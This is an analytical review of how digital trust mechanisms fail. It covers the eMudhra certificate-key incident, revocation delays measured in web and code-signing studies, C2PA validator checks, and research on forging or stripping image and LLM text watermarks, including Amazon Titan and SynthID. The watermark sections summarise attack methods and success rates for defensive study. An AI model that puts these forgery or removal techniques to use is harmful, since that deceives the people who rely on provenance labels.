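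Brian Fox of the software security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of the trust lists inside their products. He expected old releases, embedded devices and vendors' tools to stay exposed longest. The eight certificates were due to expire in April 2040, so a device that never updates and never checks for revocation could accept forgeries for more than 13 years. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* also reported that servers and apps needed manual patching.

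It is unknown whether anyone misused the keys before 17 October. CERT-In had seen no malicious use by 21 October, and the Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) noted that the major browsers had a safeguard that would have exposed attempts against their users. There is more reason for concern outside those browsers. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026), published on 30 October, examined signs of attempted exploitation and how much of the internet was still exposed. Antipov's *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам* (2026) reported that Cloudflare had found suspicious connections even after the revocation, and according to its headline, thousands of devices continued to trust false certificates. Some such connections may come from researchers testing the flaw, so they do not measure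 successful attacks.

eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would leave the global market for website certificates. The business brought in only about 1 per cent of its revenue, but Otto reports that its shares fell 40 per cent in the two days after the disclosure. The company promised to keep its revocation and status services running until every certificate it had issued has expired or been replaced. If a C2PA certificate authority made the same promise, it would be less useful, because people may want to check a photograph long after the certificate behind it has expired.

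The investigations continue. India's IT ministry set up a special team and said that domestic digital signature services were unaffected (The New Indian Express, *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident*, 2026). By 30 October, eMudhra had appointed KPMG as an outside reviewer (webindia123, *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident*, 2026), but KPMG's findings do not appear to be public yet. In *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, Hochstein (2026) quotes a preliminary explanation, apparently from an eMudhra employee, that a flaw in the script for that day's key ceremony caused the incident. On 16 November, CERT-In warned of a separate flaw in the company's emBridge software, which could reveal file names on users' computers but not keys (Business Standard, *After certificate-key flaw, CERT-In flags fresh vulnerability in eMudhra*,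 2026).

eMudhra was lucky in one respect. It says that none of the eight intermediate certificates had ever issued a certificate to a customer. There were no honest signatures under them to protect, so everyone could reject the keys outright without choosing a revocation date. The honest sites that did suffer had certificates elsewhere under the same root, and they could replace them. If camera makers had been using the eight certificates since April 2025, rejecting them would have invalidated up to 18 months of genuine photographs. The incident is thus a fair guide to how unevenly a block would reach C2PA validators, many of which are also parts of other programs, but it makes the cost of blocking look much lower than it would be for media.

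### The four cases compared

The time to discovery starts at the first false certificate or signature, except for eMudhra, where it starts when the keys were created. The time to blocking starts at discovery.

| | DigiNotar | Stuxnet | HDCP | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders obtained | Use of a CA's keys, with at least 531 false certificates | Use of two companies' code-signing keys | The master key for all devices | Private keys of eight intermediate certificates |
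| Time to discovery | 9 days for the company, 7 weeks for the public | Nearly 5 months for Realtek's key, days for JMicron's | Unknown | 18 months |
| Time to blocking | 6 weeks from the company's discovery, 1 or 2 days from the public's | 4 weeks for Realtek's certificate, 5 days for JMicron's | Never, for equipment already sold | Under 3 hours in Firefox, 3 days in Microsoft's products |
| Who remained exposed | Users of devices without updates | Owners of infected computers | Film studios and broadcasters | Users of software with its own trust list |
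| Earlier honest signatures | Websites replaced theirs; signed documents lost support | At risk from an early revocation date | None; old equipment kept the old keys | None under the eight certificates |
| Nearest media equivalent | A compromised C2PA certificate authority | A stolen C2PA signing key | A leaked watermark key | A C2PA intermediate certificate that had not yet issued any others |

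## How well revocation works when measured

The breaches described so far are single cases that became famous because they went badly, but researchers have also measured revocation across many thousands of certificates. Three weeks after a flaw exposed web servers' keys in 2014, owners had revoked fewer than one in seven of the affected certificates. In a large 2015 test, no mobile browser checked for revocation. In 2017, CAs took a median of 38 days to revoke code-signing certificates after malware signed with them was discovered. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for content credentials.

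### Website keys after Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many web servers use for encrypted connections. It became public on 7 April 2014, two years after the first vulnerable version was released. Attackers could use it to read parts of a server's memory, which might include the private key, and the server kept no record of the intrusion. Owners therefore had to assume their keys had been stolen. They needed to patch the software, get a certificate for a new key, and have the CA revoke the old certificate.

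Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, tracked the certificates of the million most popular websites through roughly weekly internet scans. They found 107,712 certificates whose keys Heartbleed could have exposed. By the end of April, owners had replaced 26.7 per cent of them and revoked less than 13 per cent.

Owners did not revoke 60 per cent of the certificates that they evidently replaced because of Heartbleed, so anyone who had stolen an old key could still impersonate the site. Some of the old certificates were valid until 2020. In 4.1 per cent of the replacements, the new certificate used the same key as the old one, so replacing it gave no protection against someone who had stolen that key.

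Revocations dropped at weekends, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act. The CAs' publishing systems did not cause it, since about 95 per cent of revocation lists were less than a day old when Zhang and colleagues downloaded them. Owners of "extended validation" certificates, for which CAs check the applicant's identity more thoroughly, were hardly quicker. Weeks later, 67 per cent of these certificates were still unreplaced and 88 per cent unrevoked, according to a summary by Northeastern University.

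A camera maker that learns its key may have leaked, but has no evidence of misuse, would be in much the same position as these website owners, whose keys were vulnerable but not necessarily stolen. A company that knows a thief is using its key would presumably act faster.

### Browsers in 2015

A revocation protects people only if their software looks for it. Liu, Tome and colleagues built 244 tests for *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), each on its own web server, with certificates from a certificate authority they had created. They revoked one of the certificates in some tests and made the revocation status unavailable in others. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

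No browser with default settings both detected every revocation and rejected every certificate whose status it couldn't obtain. Internet Explorer checked the most. Chrome on a Mac checked only extended validation certificates, and browsers on iPhones, Android phones and Windows phones didn't check any. The Android browsers requested a stored status response from websites but connected even when the response was "revoked".

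Checking whether a certificate had been revoked used bandwidth and delayed page loads. For the median certificate, a browser would have had to download a 51-kilobyte revocation list, and the largest list was 76 megabytes. An OCSP query to the CA's server used less than a kilobyte and often took under a quarter of a second, but the browser had to wait for the answer before it could safely load the page. Google instead sent Chrome a short list of revocations it considered important. The list contained 0.35 per cent of all the revocations the researchers knew about.

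Liu and colleagues describe a stalemate in which website owners saw little reason to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw little reason to check because owners rarely revoked them. The same could happen with C2PA, where few signers have yet had to revoke anything.

### How long abused code-signing certificates stayed valid

Measurements of signed software are more relevant to media, since both rely on time-stamps. For *The Broken Shield* (2018), Kim, Kwon and colleagues collected 145,582 certificates that developers or criminals had used to sign Windows programs. They also checked 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. They had to check daily because a list gives the date from which a revocation applies, not the date the CA published it.

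During those months, CAs revoked 2,617 certificates. The researchers could link 254 of them to malware that antivirus companies had already detected, and measured the delay from the first detection to the published revocation. The delay ranged from one day to 1,553 days, with a median of 38 days and an average of 171. A minority of certificates stayed valid for years, which raised the average. Industry rules gave CAs seven days, unless the certificate's owner had a good reason for delay.

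These figures leave out certificates that CAs never revoked and the time before anyone detected the malware. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days after signing.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how many abused certificates nobody had noticed, with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one security company knows of 100 abused certificates and another knows of 80, with 20 on both lists. The first company has found a quarter of the second's certificates. If it has also found a quarter of all the others, there must be about 400 in total. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ certificates and share p of them, the estimated total is

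N = n₁n₂ / p

The researchers applied this to data from the security company Symantec and from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. They estimated that in most weeks between 1,004 and 1,786 abused certificates were in use and not yet revoked, on average 2.74 times as many as the two sources together had seen. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which makes their lists overlap more and lowers the estimate.

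### Revocation dates that left malware valid

A CA that revokes a code-signing certificate must choose a revocation date, like the photo agency. An early date invalidates honest files, while a late one leaves forgeries valid. To avoid leaving malware valid, the CA can date the revocation to the day it issued the certificate. This is a hard revocation, and it invalidates everything the certificate ever signed. In a soft revocation, the CA picks a later date, and programs time-stamped before then stay valid.

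In 2017, CAs mostly chose soft revocation. Of the 5,410 revoked certificates that Kim and colleagues found, only 17.2 per cent were hard-revoked. In 132 cases the revocation date was later than the certificate's own expiry date. Such a revocation has no effect on time-stamped files, because a signature made after expiry would have failed anyway.

The researchers had signing dates for programs under 891 certificates with soft revocations. For 45 of these certificates, the revocation date was 1 to 1,019 days after the first known malware signature. As a result, the signatures on 250 of 4,716 malicious files remained valid, and Windows gave no warning about them when someone opened the files. (The paper's summary table has higher counts, 62 certificates and 402 files, without explaining the difference.) The researchers treat these dates as errors by the CAs. Some may have been reasonable guesses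 that later discoveries proved wrong, although a CA could then have moved the date earlier.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the check on malware collected up to 2024. The two studies drew their samples differently, so the rows below do not show a trend. The older sample includes revoked certificates that may never have signed malware, which probably makes its error rate look lower.

| | Kim and colleagues (2018) | Zhao and colleagues (2026) |
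|---|---|---|
| Certificates examined | 145,582, for all kinds of software | 11,797, all used to sign malware |
| Revoked | 5,410 (3.7%) | 2,072 (17.6%) |
| Hard revocations | 17.2% of revoked certificates | 69.5% of 1,354 revoked certificates with time-stamped malware |
| Revocation dated too late | 45 of 891 soft revocations | 322 of the same 1,354 (23.8%) |
| Malicious files still valid because of the date | 250 (5.3%) | 2,792 (10.2%) |

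Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) recommended hard revocation after finding that time-stamped malware remained valid despite revocation, and the newer data show a high share of hard revocations. Hard revocation suits certificates that criminals obtained under a false name, since there are no harmless programs to protect. It does more damage when a thief has stolen a working company's key. Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78 per cent of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft, so no single revocation date could have separated those programs from the malware. Both studies counted malware that stayed valid but not harmless programs that stopped validating, so the damage from hard revocation is unknown.

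In the newer study, CAs had revoked only about one in six abused certificates, so most had no revocation date. Of 228,206 malware files signed under recognised CAs, 91,346 still passed Microsoft's verification tool, including its revocation check, when the researchers wrote the paper.

### Status information that disappears

Software can act on a revocation only while the CA keeps publishing it. The CA needs to do so only briefly for websites, but may need to do so for decades for time-stamped programs and photographs.

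Kim and colleagues found 788 certificates in their sample with no address where software could look up their status. Thirteen revocation lists were unreachable throughout the study, and the domain name for one had lapsed and was for sale. Revocation is supposed to be permanent, as APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) notes, but 278 certificates were later removed from revocation lists. One CA explained that its system had been deleting entries once the certificates expired. That would be harmless for a website, but a time-stamped program could become valid again.

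For another 19 certificates, the CA's revocation list showed a revocation, but its OCSP server returned "good". Windows checked OCSP first and skipped the list if the response was "good", so it accepted malware signed under those certificates. C2PA validators can check revocation only through OCSP, so they would also accept signatures made under such certificates.

Zhao and colleagues found a problem that is harder to fix, which they call ghost certificates. Revocation status responses must also be signed, and by default Windows accepts only a signature from the intermediate certificate that issued the certificate being checked. When the intermediate expires, the CA may have to destroy the intermediate's private key. It then can't sign a revocation that Windows will accept, even if someone proves that criminals control the certificate. Of 9,725 abused certificates that CAs had not revoked,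 3,789 met these conditions, and one major CA confirmed that it could not revoke a certificate the researchers had reported. The number will grow because every intermediate certificate eventually expires.

### Why programs accept a certificate without a status

Most software that fails to get a certificate's revocation status treats the certificate as good, a policy known as soft failure. The general standard for certificates calls the status "undetermined" but doesn't specify what to do about it. Browser makers mostly chose to connect, because users blame the browser if it refuses to open a page that every other browser opens. Refusing would also make each CA's status server a single point of failure and an attractive target for anyone who wanted to take thousands of websites offline.

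Liu and colleagues disagree with this policy. They argue that browsers can store answers for reuse, that CAs can spread the load over many servers, and that visible failures would push unreliable CAs to improve. Internet Explorer became stricter between versions. When it couldn't get the status of a website's own certificate, version 10 asked the user whether to continue, and version 11 refused to continue.

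Soft failure has a serious weakness on the web, because someone who impersonates a site on a café's wi-fi network can also block the browser's query to the CA. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* attributes this argument to Adam Langley, a Google engineer. The argument helps explain why Google turned to lists that Chrome receives in advance.

Photographs are different because a forger rarely controls the network connections of the people who will see them. A brief outage of the revocation server would therefore help the forger deceive only a few viewers. The forger benefits with every viewer if the server has shut down permanently or the validator never checks for revocation.

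However, refusing photographs that lack a status answer would block genuine ones. Suppose readers open a million genuine photographs a day, none with a stored status answer, and the CA's server answers 99.9 per cent of queries. A validator that insists on an answer would reject 1,000 of them every day. It would reject all of them if the CA went out of business, and any that someone opened without an internet connection. GraalVM's *eMudhra certificate compromise*, a notice for users of a tool for building Java programs, similarly warns that after someone turns on revocation checking, missing or outdated status information can make legitimate connections fail.

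Validators could also show when a certificate's revocation status is unknown. The open-source library *c2pa 0.85.2* already has separate codes for a revoked certificate, an unrevoked certificate, and an OCSP server it couldn't reach. But readers benefit only if the website or app built on the library displays the difference.

### What has changed on the web by 2026

The 2015 browser results are out of date. Firefox read no revocation lists then, but it now uses Mozilla's CRLite, which compresses revocation data enough to send it to every user. The browser checks certificates against its own copy, so it doesn't have to wait for a CA's server or disclose which site the user is visiting.

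Programs other than browsers are only starting to check for revoked certificates, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next*. OpenSSL still doesn't check for revocation by default, so many programs that rely on it kept trusting eMudhra's weak certificates after browsers had blocked them. Ubuntu 26.10, a version of Linux, added CRLite data to the download program curl. When its developers ran the same command on two releases, the older one connected to a site with a revoked certificate and the new one refused. The data refreshes every six hours. Ubuntu's next release is planned to include the check in OpenSSL, which would extend it to most of the more than 1,000 software packages that use the library directly.

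Website CAs have been moving away from OCSP. Trustico's *Revocation Status Errors on a Valid SSL Certificate*, a help page from a company that sells certificates, describes OCSP as now optional and revocation lists as the dependable source. C2PA still relies on OCSP. The CAs on its trust list can keep their OCSP servers running regardless of what website CAs do, but C2PA will benefit less from the web's newer tools. CRLite's data covers website certificates, so a C2PA validator can't use it to check a camera's certificate.

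Website certificates also expire sooner now. They last at most 200 days as of March 2026, and the limit will fall further, according to SSLTrust's *What is OCSP, Certificate Revocation?*, a guide from another seller. A thief who stole a website key through a flaw like Heartbleed could use it for months instead of years, even if the owner never revoked the certificate. Short lifetimes help less with media, because forgeries the thief time-stamped before the certificate expired stay valid.

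### Tests of C2PA validators

The only published test of revocation checking across C2PA validators appears to be by Golaszewski and colleagues, from April 2026. Adobe's Inspect tool accepted a signature made with a revoked Nikon certificate. The other validator, Verifieddit, correctly rejected the signature but didn't report the revocation, so the result doesn't prove that it checked for one.

A failure rate can't be estimated from a single image, but the result agrees with PetaPixel's earlier report that public tools did not check revocation by default. Golaszewski and colleagues also write that many conforming validators fail to check revocation properly. They attribute some of the inconsistency to C2PA's conformance programme, which sets no security requirements for validators and relies largely on companies' reports on their own products. A buyer therefore can't assume that a conforming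 product checks for revoked certificates.

Even a validator that checks for revocation may miss one, because the specification lets a stored "good" response override a "revoked" one. Credential-checking code that Google hosts publicly applies this rule.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether social platforms check for revocation. YouTube's label on Buchanan's false video does not show whether YouTube checks, because there is no sign that Google had revoked the certificate behind it. A simple test would be to upload existing files with revoked Nikon certificates and see which platforms still display a credential.

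### What the figures can predict for media

The exact rates won't carry over to signed media. The 38-day median is counted from when an antivirus program detects the malware, and antivirus companies scan millions of files for suspicious behaviour. No one examines signed photographs on that scale. A forged picture of a famous event might be exposed within hours because so many people look at it, while a forged photograph in an insurance claim might never be exposed. An average for media would depend mostly on which kind of forgery was more common.

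C2PA also has far fewer CAs and signers than Windows software, and some of those signers can revoke certificates in bulk, as Nikon did when it revoked every certificate for its service at once. This could make revocation quicker than it was for code signing, where a CA usually investigates one customer at a time. Zhao and colleagues could establish the cause of abuse for only 602 of the 23,252 abused code-signing certificates they examined, which included those behind unwanted but less harmful programs. Of the 602, 284 involved stolen keys, and the other 318 went to people who had used a false identity. If most C2PA abuse came from stolen keys, each revocation would put more honest files at risk.

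The causes of these failures are a better guide to content provenance than the rates. Owners replaced keys without revoking the old certificates, software skipped checks that slowed it down, and CAs chose revocation dates before they knew when the abuse had started. The same could happen with photographs, and losing old status information could be worse for them. People replace most programs within a few years, but a court or an archive may need to check a photograph decades after the intermediate certificate above it has expired. If the CA can no longer sign status answers by then, the certificate behind a newly discovered forgery would be as hard to revoke as the ghost certificates on Windows.

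## Watermarks copied or removed without the key

A watermark can fail without anyone stealing a secret. In 2025, three groups of researchers forged image watermarks without the key, the encoder or the decoder, and one group succeeded against a system that Amazon used commercially. Much less evidence exists about Google's SynthID, and there appears to be no published test of the tools said to remove the watermark from Claude's text.

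### How researchers score a forgery

The detectors in these studies compare the bits they read from an image with the expected string. An unmarked image matches about half the bits by chance, so the operator sets a threshold well above half. *WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 40-bit string, for which a threshold of 26 matching bits keeps the false positive rate under 5 per cent.

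Most of the success rates below use that lenient 5 per cent standard. Google DeepMind's 0.1 per cent standard for SynthID would require 31 matches out of 40. A forgery that barely passes in one of these studies might fail against a stricter detector.

A forger also wants the picture to look unchanged. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

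MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At 30 decibels the MSE is 0.001, so a typical pixel is off by about 3 per cent of the full range. Dong and colleagues treat changes that score above 30 decibels as generally invisible to people.

### Copying a mark from a single image

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Watermarks Leak* that making watermarks survive edits also makes them easier to copy. A mark that survives compression must be stronger, or cover more of the picture, than one that doesn't, so anyone with the picture has more traces of the mark. Ba and colleagues found that an ordinary image-recognition network picked up similar traces in different pictures marked by the same scheme.

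Their attacker has one marked image but not the unmarked original, and can't query the detector. They tried to forge five publicly available watermarks on 100 clean photographs. The detectors accepted every forgery for three schemes, 91 per cent for a fourth and 18 per cent for the fifth, RivaGAN. (The paper gives the average as 85 per cent, but the five rates average 82.) A rival method that needed access to the encoder did about as well on some schemes and worse on others.

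The forged pictures had a PSNR of 33 to 34 decibels. They did less well on structural similarity, which measures how closely the patterns in two images match and is 1 for identical images. They scored between 0.68 and 0.83, so a careful viewer might notice something wrong.

Ba and colleagues also tried to erase seven watermarks, and succeeded in 77 to 100 per cent of cases on one set of photographs and 45 to 100 per cent on another. Part of this success is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because plain JPEG compression erased the most fragile watermark 93 per cent of the time on the first set. But compression never erased the two toughest watermarks, which the new method removed from 87 and 100 per cent of the same photographs.

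All seven schemes were open research projects rather than commercial products. The attack also had limited success against Tree-Ring, a scheme that shapes the image as the AI model generates it instead of adding a faint pattern afterwards.

### Amazon's watermark

Dong and colleagues assumed that the attacker can collect thousands of marked images from an AI service, all carrying the same hidden string, but knows nothing else about the watermark. With 5,000 images, their forgeries passed the detectors of four open schemes 97 per cent of the time on average. An earlier method with the same limited access succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Another reached 94 per cent, but it needed pairs of marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures, which AI services don't normally give users.

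They then tried a commercial system, Amazon's Titan image generator. Amazon let customers check whether a picture came from Titan, so the researchers could see whether their forgeries worked. They left out Google's SynthID because Google offered no comparable access to its detector at the time.

Researchers generated 5,000 pictures with Amazon's Titan image generator and copied the watermark onto four sets of 100 other images. Amazon's detector attributed every image in three of the sets to Titan, and 99 in the fourth, usually with its highest confidence rating. It also labeled real photographs as Titan images.

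The researchers reported the problem to Amazon and worked with it on a solution. On 28 March 2025, Amazon released an update that it said "improves the watermark detection robustness" of Titan and a newer generator, Nova Canvas, and required no action from customers. No forgery rate seems to have been published for the updated system, so outsiders can't tell how much the change helped. Amazon also said it had maintained its existing detection accuracy. If that means the detector still recognises pictures from before the update, it may also accept forgeries copied from them.

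Dong and colleagues tested a few defences. One was to add noise to a picture or compress it and see how quickly the watermark faded, since copied marks tended to fade faster than genuine ones. This didn't work reliably, because slight earlier processing makes a genuine picture's mark just as fragile.

Another defence was to pick the hidden string at random from a pool, so that the attacker's samples no longer shared one pattern. With 100 possible strings, the attack's success rate fell to between 73 and 78 per cent. It rose again to between 93 and 96 per cent when the attacker collected 20,000 images, which the researchers estimated would cost about $800. These forgeries had only about 72 per cent of the bits correct, compared with 95 per cent for forgeries of a single fixed string. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a 40-bit scheme would reject the average forgery made against random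 strings but still easily accept the average forgery of a fixed string. Random strings may therefore be more useful to an operator who sets a strict threshold than the study's success rates suggest.

Tree-Ring did best. The detector accepted 3 to 6 per cent of the forgeries, about as many as it would accept by chance.

### Why some marks transfer to other pictures

*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi et al., 2025), a study from Meta's FAIR laboratory and ETH Zurich, helps explain why forgery works on some watermarks and not on others. The researchers trained a model to tell clean photographs from ones with artificial blemishes. Although the model never saw a real watermark in training, it could separate an unknown watermark from a single marked image.

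In the study, 100, 83, 83 and 61 per cent of the hidden bits matched on four schemes, where 50 per cent is chance. The study does not report how often a detector accepted the forgery. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was about 31 decibels, and the method sometimes blurred fine natural textures such as water.

The significance of these percentages depends on the length of the string. MBRS, one of the schemes with 83 per cent, hides 256 bits, and an unmarked image would essentially never match 212 of them. The 61 per cent was for TrustMark, which Souček and colleagues describe as very difficult to forge. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would reject that forgery if the string had 100 bits, because an unmarked image would match 61 or more of them about twice in 100 tries. It would accept the forgery if the string had 256 bits, because the same percentage would then occur by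 chance only about three times in 10,000.

Souček and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each scheme ties the mark to the image. Some encoders add nearly the same pattern to every image, so averaging many marked images reveals it. Video Seal's encoder adapts the pattern to each image, so averaging doesn't work, but its decoder depends little on the image and accepts a pattern taken from a different one. TrustMark's encoder and decoder both depend on the image. The researchers recommend training decoders to reject marks taken from other images.

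The table shows the forgery results of the three studies together. A range covers several sets of test images.

| Watermark | Ba and colleagues, from 1 image: forgeries accepted | Dong and colleagues, from 5,000 images: forgeries accepted | Souček and colleagues, from 1 image: bits matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMoG | 100% | | |
| StegaStamp | 100% | | |
| CIN | 100% | | 100% |
| HiDDeN | 91% | 99.8–100% | |
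| RivaGAN | 18% | 97–100% | |
| Stable Signature | | 99.8–100% | |
| DWT-DCT | | 86–95% | |
| Amazon Titan | | 99–100% | |
| MBRS | | | 83% |
| Video Seal | | | 83% |
| TrustMark | | | 61% |

RivaGAN withstood most forgeries made from a single image but almost none made by an attacker with 5,000 images. A scheme that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another. TrustMark's good result applies to an attacker with at most 1,000 images. Tree-Ring has the opposite weakness to RivaGAN. It resisted Dong and colleagues' attack, but Aremu and colleagues cite two other methods that forge its watermark from one image, and they reproduce one of these methods.

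### Text watermarks and random keys

Researchers had shown earlier that text watermarks are open to the same kind of copying. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev collected watermarked text from a model, learned the watermark's pattern and reproduced it in their own text.

Aremu and colleagues ran this attack again to test their defence. They counted a forgery as successful only if the detector accepted it and the text was harmful, meaning something the provider's model would normally refuse to write. With up to 100 samples of marked text, the attack succeeded at most 9 per cent of the time. With 10,000 samples, the success rate reached 79 per cent for an attacker who had the provider's own model and 63 per cent for one with a weaker substitute. When they dropped the harm requirement, the rate rose as high as 100 per cent.

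Their defence, as described earlier, chooses among several keys at random and accepts a text only if exactly one responds. If each of r keys responds to a forgery independently with probability p, the chance of this is

rp(1 − p)^(r−1)

With four keys, the chance that exactly one responds is highest when each responds with a probability p of a quarter, which gives the limit of 42 per cent. Adding keys hardly lowers this limit, which is still 39 per cent with eight keys and never falls below 37. But a forger doesn't know which p to aim for, and one who copies the pattern well does worse. If each of four keys responds 90 per cent of the time, exactly one responds in only 0.4 per cent of attempts.

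The defence did better in tests than the limit guarantees. The table gives the success rates against one version of the green-list watermark, on a standard set of harmful requests. The middle column covers the case where the provider chooses keys at random but accepts a text if any of them detects a watermark.

| Number of keys | Accept if any key responds | Accept only if exactly one responds |
|---|---|---|
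| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 3 | 61% | 35% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% |

With four keys, random choice alone reduces forgery by 24 percentage points, and the rule about exactly one key reduces it by another 30. The fall from 87 to 1 per cent mentioned earlier combines figures from two different attacks. Four keys reduced the success rate of attackers who estimate the watermark's pattern from 64–87 per cent to 15–26 per cent. The rate for attackers who train another model to imitate the marked text fell from 74–82 per cent to 1–6 per cent.

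This protection has only a small drawback for the provider. Each extra key adds another chance of a false alarm, so the detector has to apply a stricter threshold to each, and with four keys it missed 3 per cent of genuine texts. A text that triggers several keys also gives evidence of tampering that a single-key detector can't provide. But an honest user who pastes together parts of several responses can trigger several keys too, so Aremu and colleagues recommend reporting such a text as needing review rather than as a forgery.

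The defence is weaker if the attacker can sort the samples by key. When the researchers gave the attacker labelled examples, forgery succeeded up to 65 per cent of the time. Without labels, attackers succeeded 62 per cent of the time against a scheme that uses the same favoured words throughout. They reached 45 per cent against a scheme whose favoured words depend on the context, if they knew how the provider had set it up. Attackers who didn't know the setup reached at most 1 per cent with the largest number of samples.

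Random keys also reduced forgery of Tree-Ring images from 100 to 2 per cent when the attacker averaged at least 200 pictures. They don't help against an attacker who needs only one image, because one image carries only one key's mark. The defence therefore works better against attacks like that of Dong and colleagues than against those of Ba and colleagues or Souček and colleagues. For the same reason, it doesn't stop someone from changing a few words in a genuine watermarked text.

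### The dispute over SynthID

In April 2026, a software developer said they had reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark using 200 pictures from Google's Gemini and no inside access. The developer said the work showed how to strip the watermark from generated images and insert it into others. Google rejected the claim, and a spokesperson said, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks" (Weatherbed, 2026, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, The Verge).

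The developer's and Google's statements about removal are both compatible with a tool that sometimes fools the detector. The developer admitted being unable to delete the watermark and said the best result was to confuse the decoder until "it gives up". Google denied only that the tool could remove marks systematically. Its quoted reply concerns removal, not the more damaging claim that outsiders can insert the mark. Weatherbed did not try the tool, and concluded that it didn't seem to let unskilled people add or remove marks at will.

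For someone who wants to pass off an AI image as real today, preventing the decoder from detecting the watermark works as well as removing it. But a watermark that is still in the image might be detected later, because Google can retrain its decoder to be better.

An independent group could settle the dispute with a fairly simple experiment. It would first have to agree with both sides on what success rate counts as "systematic". It would then take 1,000 varied images from Google's generators, confirm that Google's detector finds the mark in each, and run the tool on them. Next, it would submit the results to the detector in random order, along with untouched copies, copies given only ordinary compression, and unmarked photographs. People would judge whether the processed pictures still looked acceptable. To test forgery, the group would use the tool to add the mark to 1,000 real photographs.

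The number of images tested matters, especially for forgery. If the detector rejected all 1,000 forged photographs, the true forgery success rate would very probably be below 0.3 per cent. If it rejected all of only 20, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 14 per cent.

No such test of the developer's tool appears to have been published. *MarkNull* (2026) describes the closest experiment, which applied several other removal attacks to 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and used Gemini to check whether each still had a watermark. SynthID withstood one of the simpler attacks but suffered what the paper calls a "catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. This is evidence against Google's general claim that SynthID is robust, though 20 images are enough only for a rough estimate of the success rate. If 15 of the 20 had lost their marks, for example, the true rate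 could be between about 51 and 91 per cent.

Gemini's watermark checks were also unreliable for part of 2026. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found that when someone uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini seemed to repeat its answer about the first file for all the others (Lead Stories' *google gemini synthid detector confuses results within same chat* (2026)). Google told the site on 16 July that it had resolved the problem. Before then, a researcher testing watermark removal could have recorded false successes if the first picture in the chat was unmarked, or missed real ones if it was marked. Tests run through Gemini in that period are reliable only if each image was checked in a separate chat.

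Broader claims about image watermarks go beyond the evidence in both directions. The University of Waterloo's announcement *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* states that its researchers' tool can remove any AI image watermark, even if the attacker doesn't know whether the image has one. No experiment can establish that for every watermark, including future ones. The theorem about random changes to AI output comes closer to a general result, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. In the other direction, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) appeared in July, shortly before *MarkNull* reported SynthID's failures.

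Removing a watermark may be detectable. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) describes detectors trained to recognise, from the final image alone, whether it has been through one of six removal methods. Such a detector could help distinguish an image whose watermark was removed from one that never had a watermark, but it might miss methods it was not trained on.

### More companies on one watermark

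More of the industry came to depend on SynthID during this dispute. In May 2026, OpenAI began putting the watermark in its images alongside C2PA credentials, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. By October, Google's detector also covered Nvidia's models, and Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that it would work with Apple's "soon".

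*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) shows why a company would want both a watermark and a credential. It examined 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that were posted on X. None still had its C2PA credential, because X strips such data from uploads. OpenAI's checker found the SynthID watermark in 36 of them, or 18 per cent. The timing of the rollout explains this low figure more than any weakness in the watermark does. The first marked images appeared only on 25 April, and most of the pictures dated from before OpenAI marked everything. The checker reported no watermark in any of the images that weren't made by AI.

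Sharing a watermark makes detection more useful to the public, because one check now covers several companies' generators. False alarms also make up a smaller share of positive results when a larger share of circulating images carries a genuine mark. The Next Web describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which SynthID exposed a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, amid rumours about his health. The mark survived even though the picture had spread through screenshots on several platforms.

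However, the more people accept that kind of result, the more a forger gains by adding the mark to a genuine photograph. If the photograph of the senator had been real, a forged watermark could have led fact-checkers to call it a fake. A successful attack on SynthID would also now affect several companies. The damage would depend on whether they use separate keys and encoders, which isn't publicly clear. Google DeepMind's design can give each partner its own hidden string, but that alone would not protect the others if they all used the same encoder and an attacker learned its general pattern.

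Attackers also have plenty of watermarked content to work with. Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry SynthID marks, up from 100 billion in May, as reported in gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Dong and colleagues needed 5,000 images to attack Amazon's watermark. The same attack might not work on SynthID, but a lack of samples would not be the reason.

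### A detector that anyone can query

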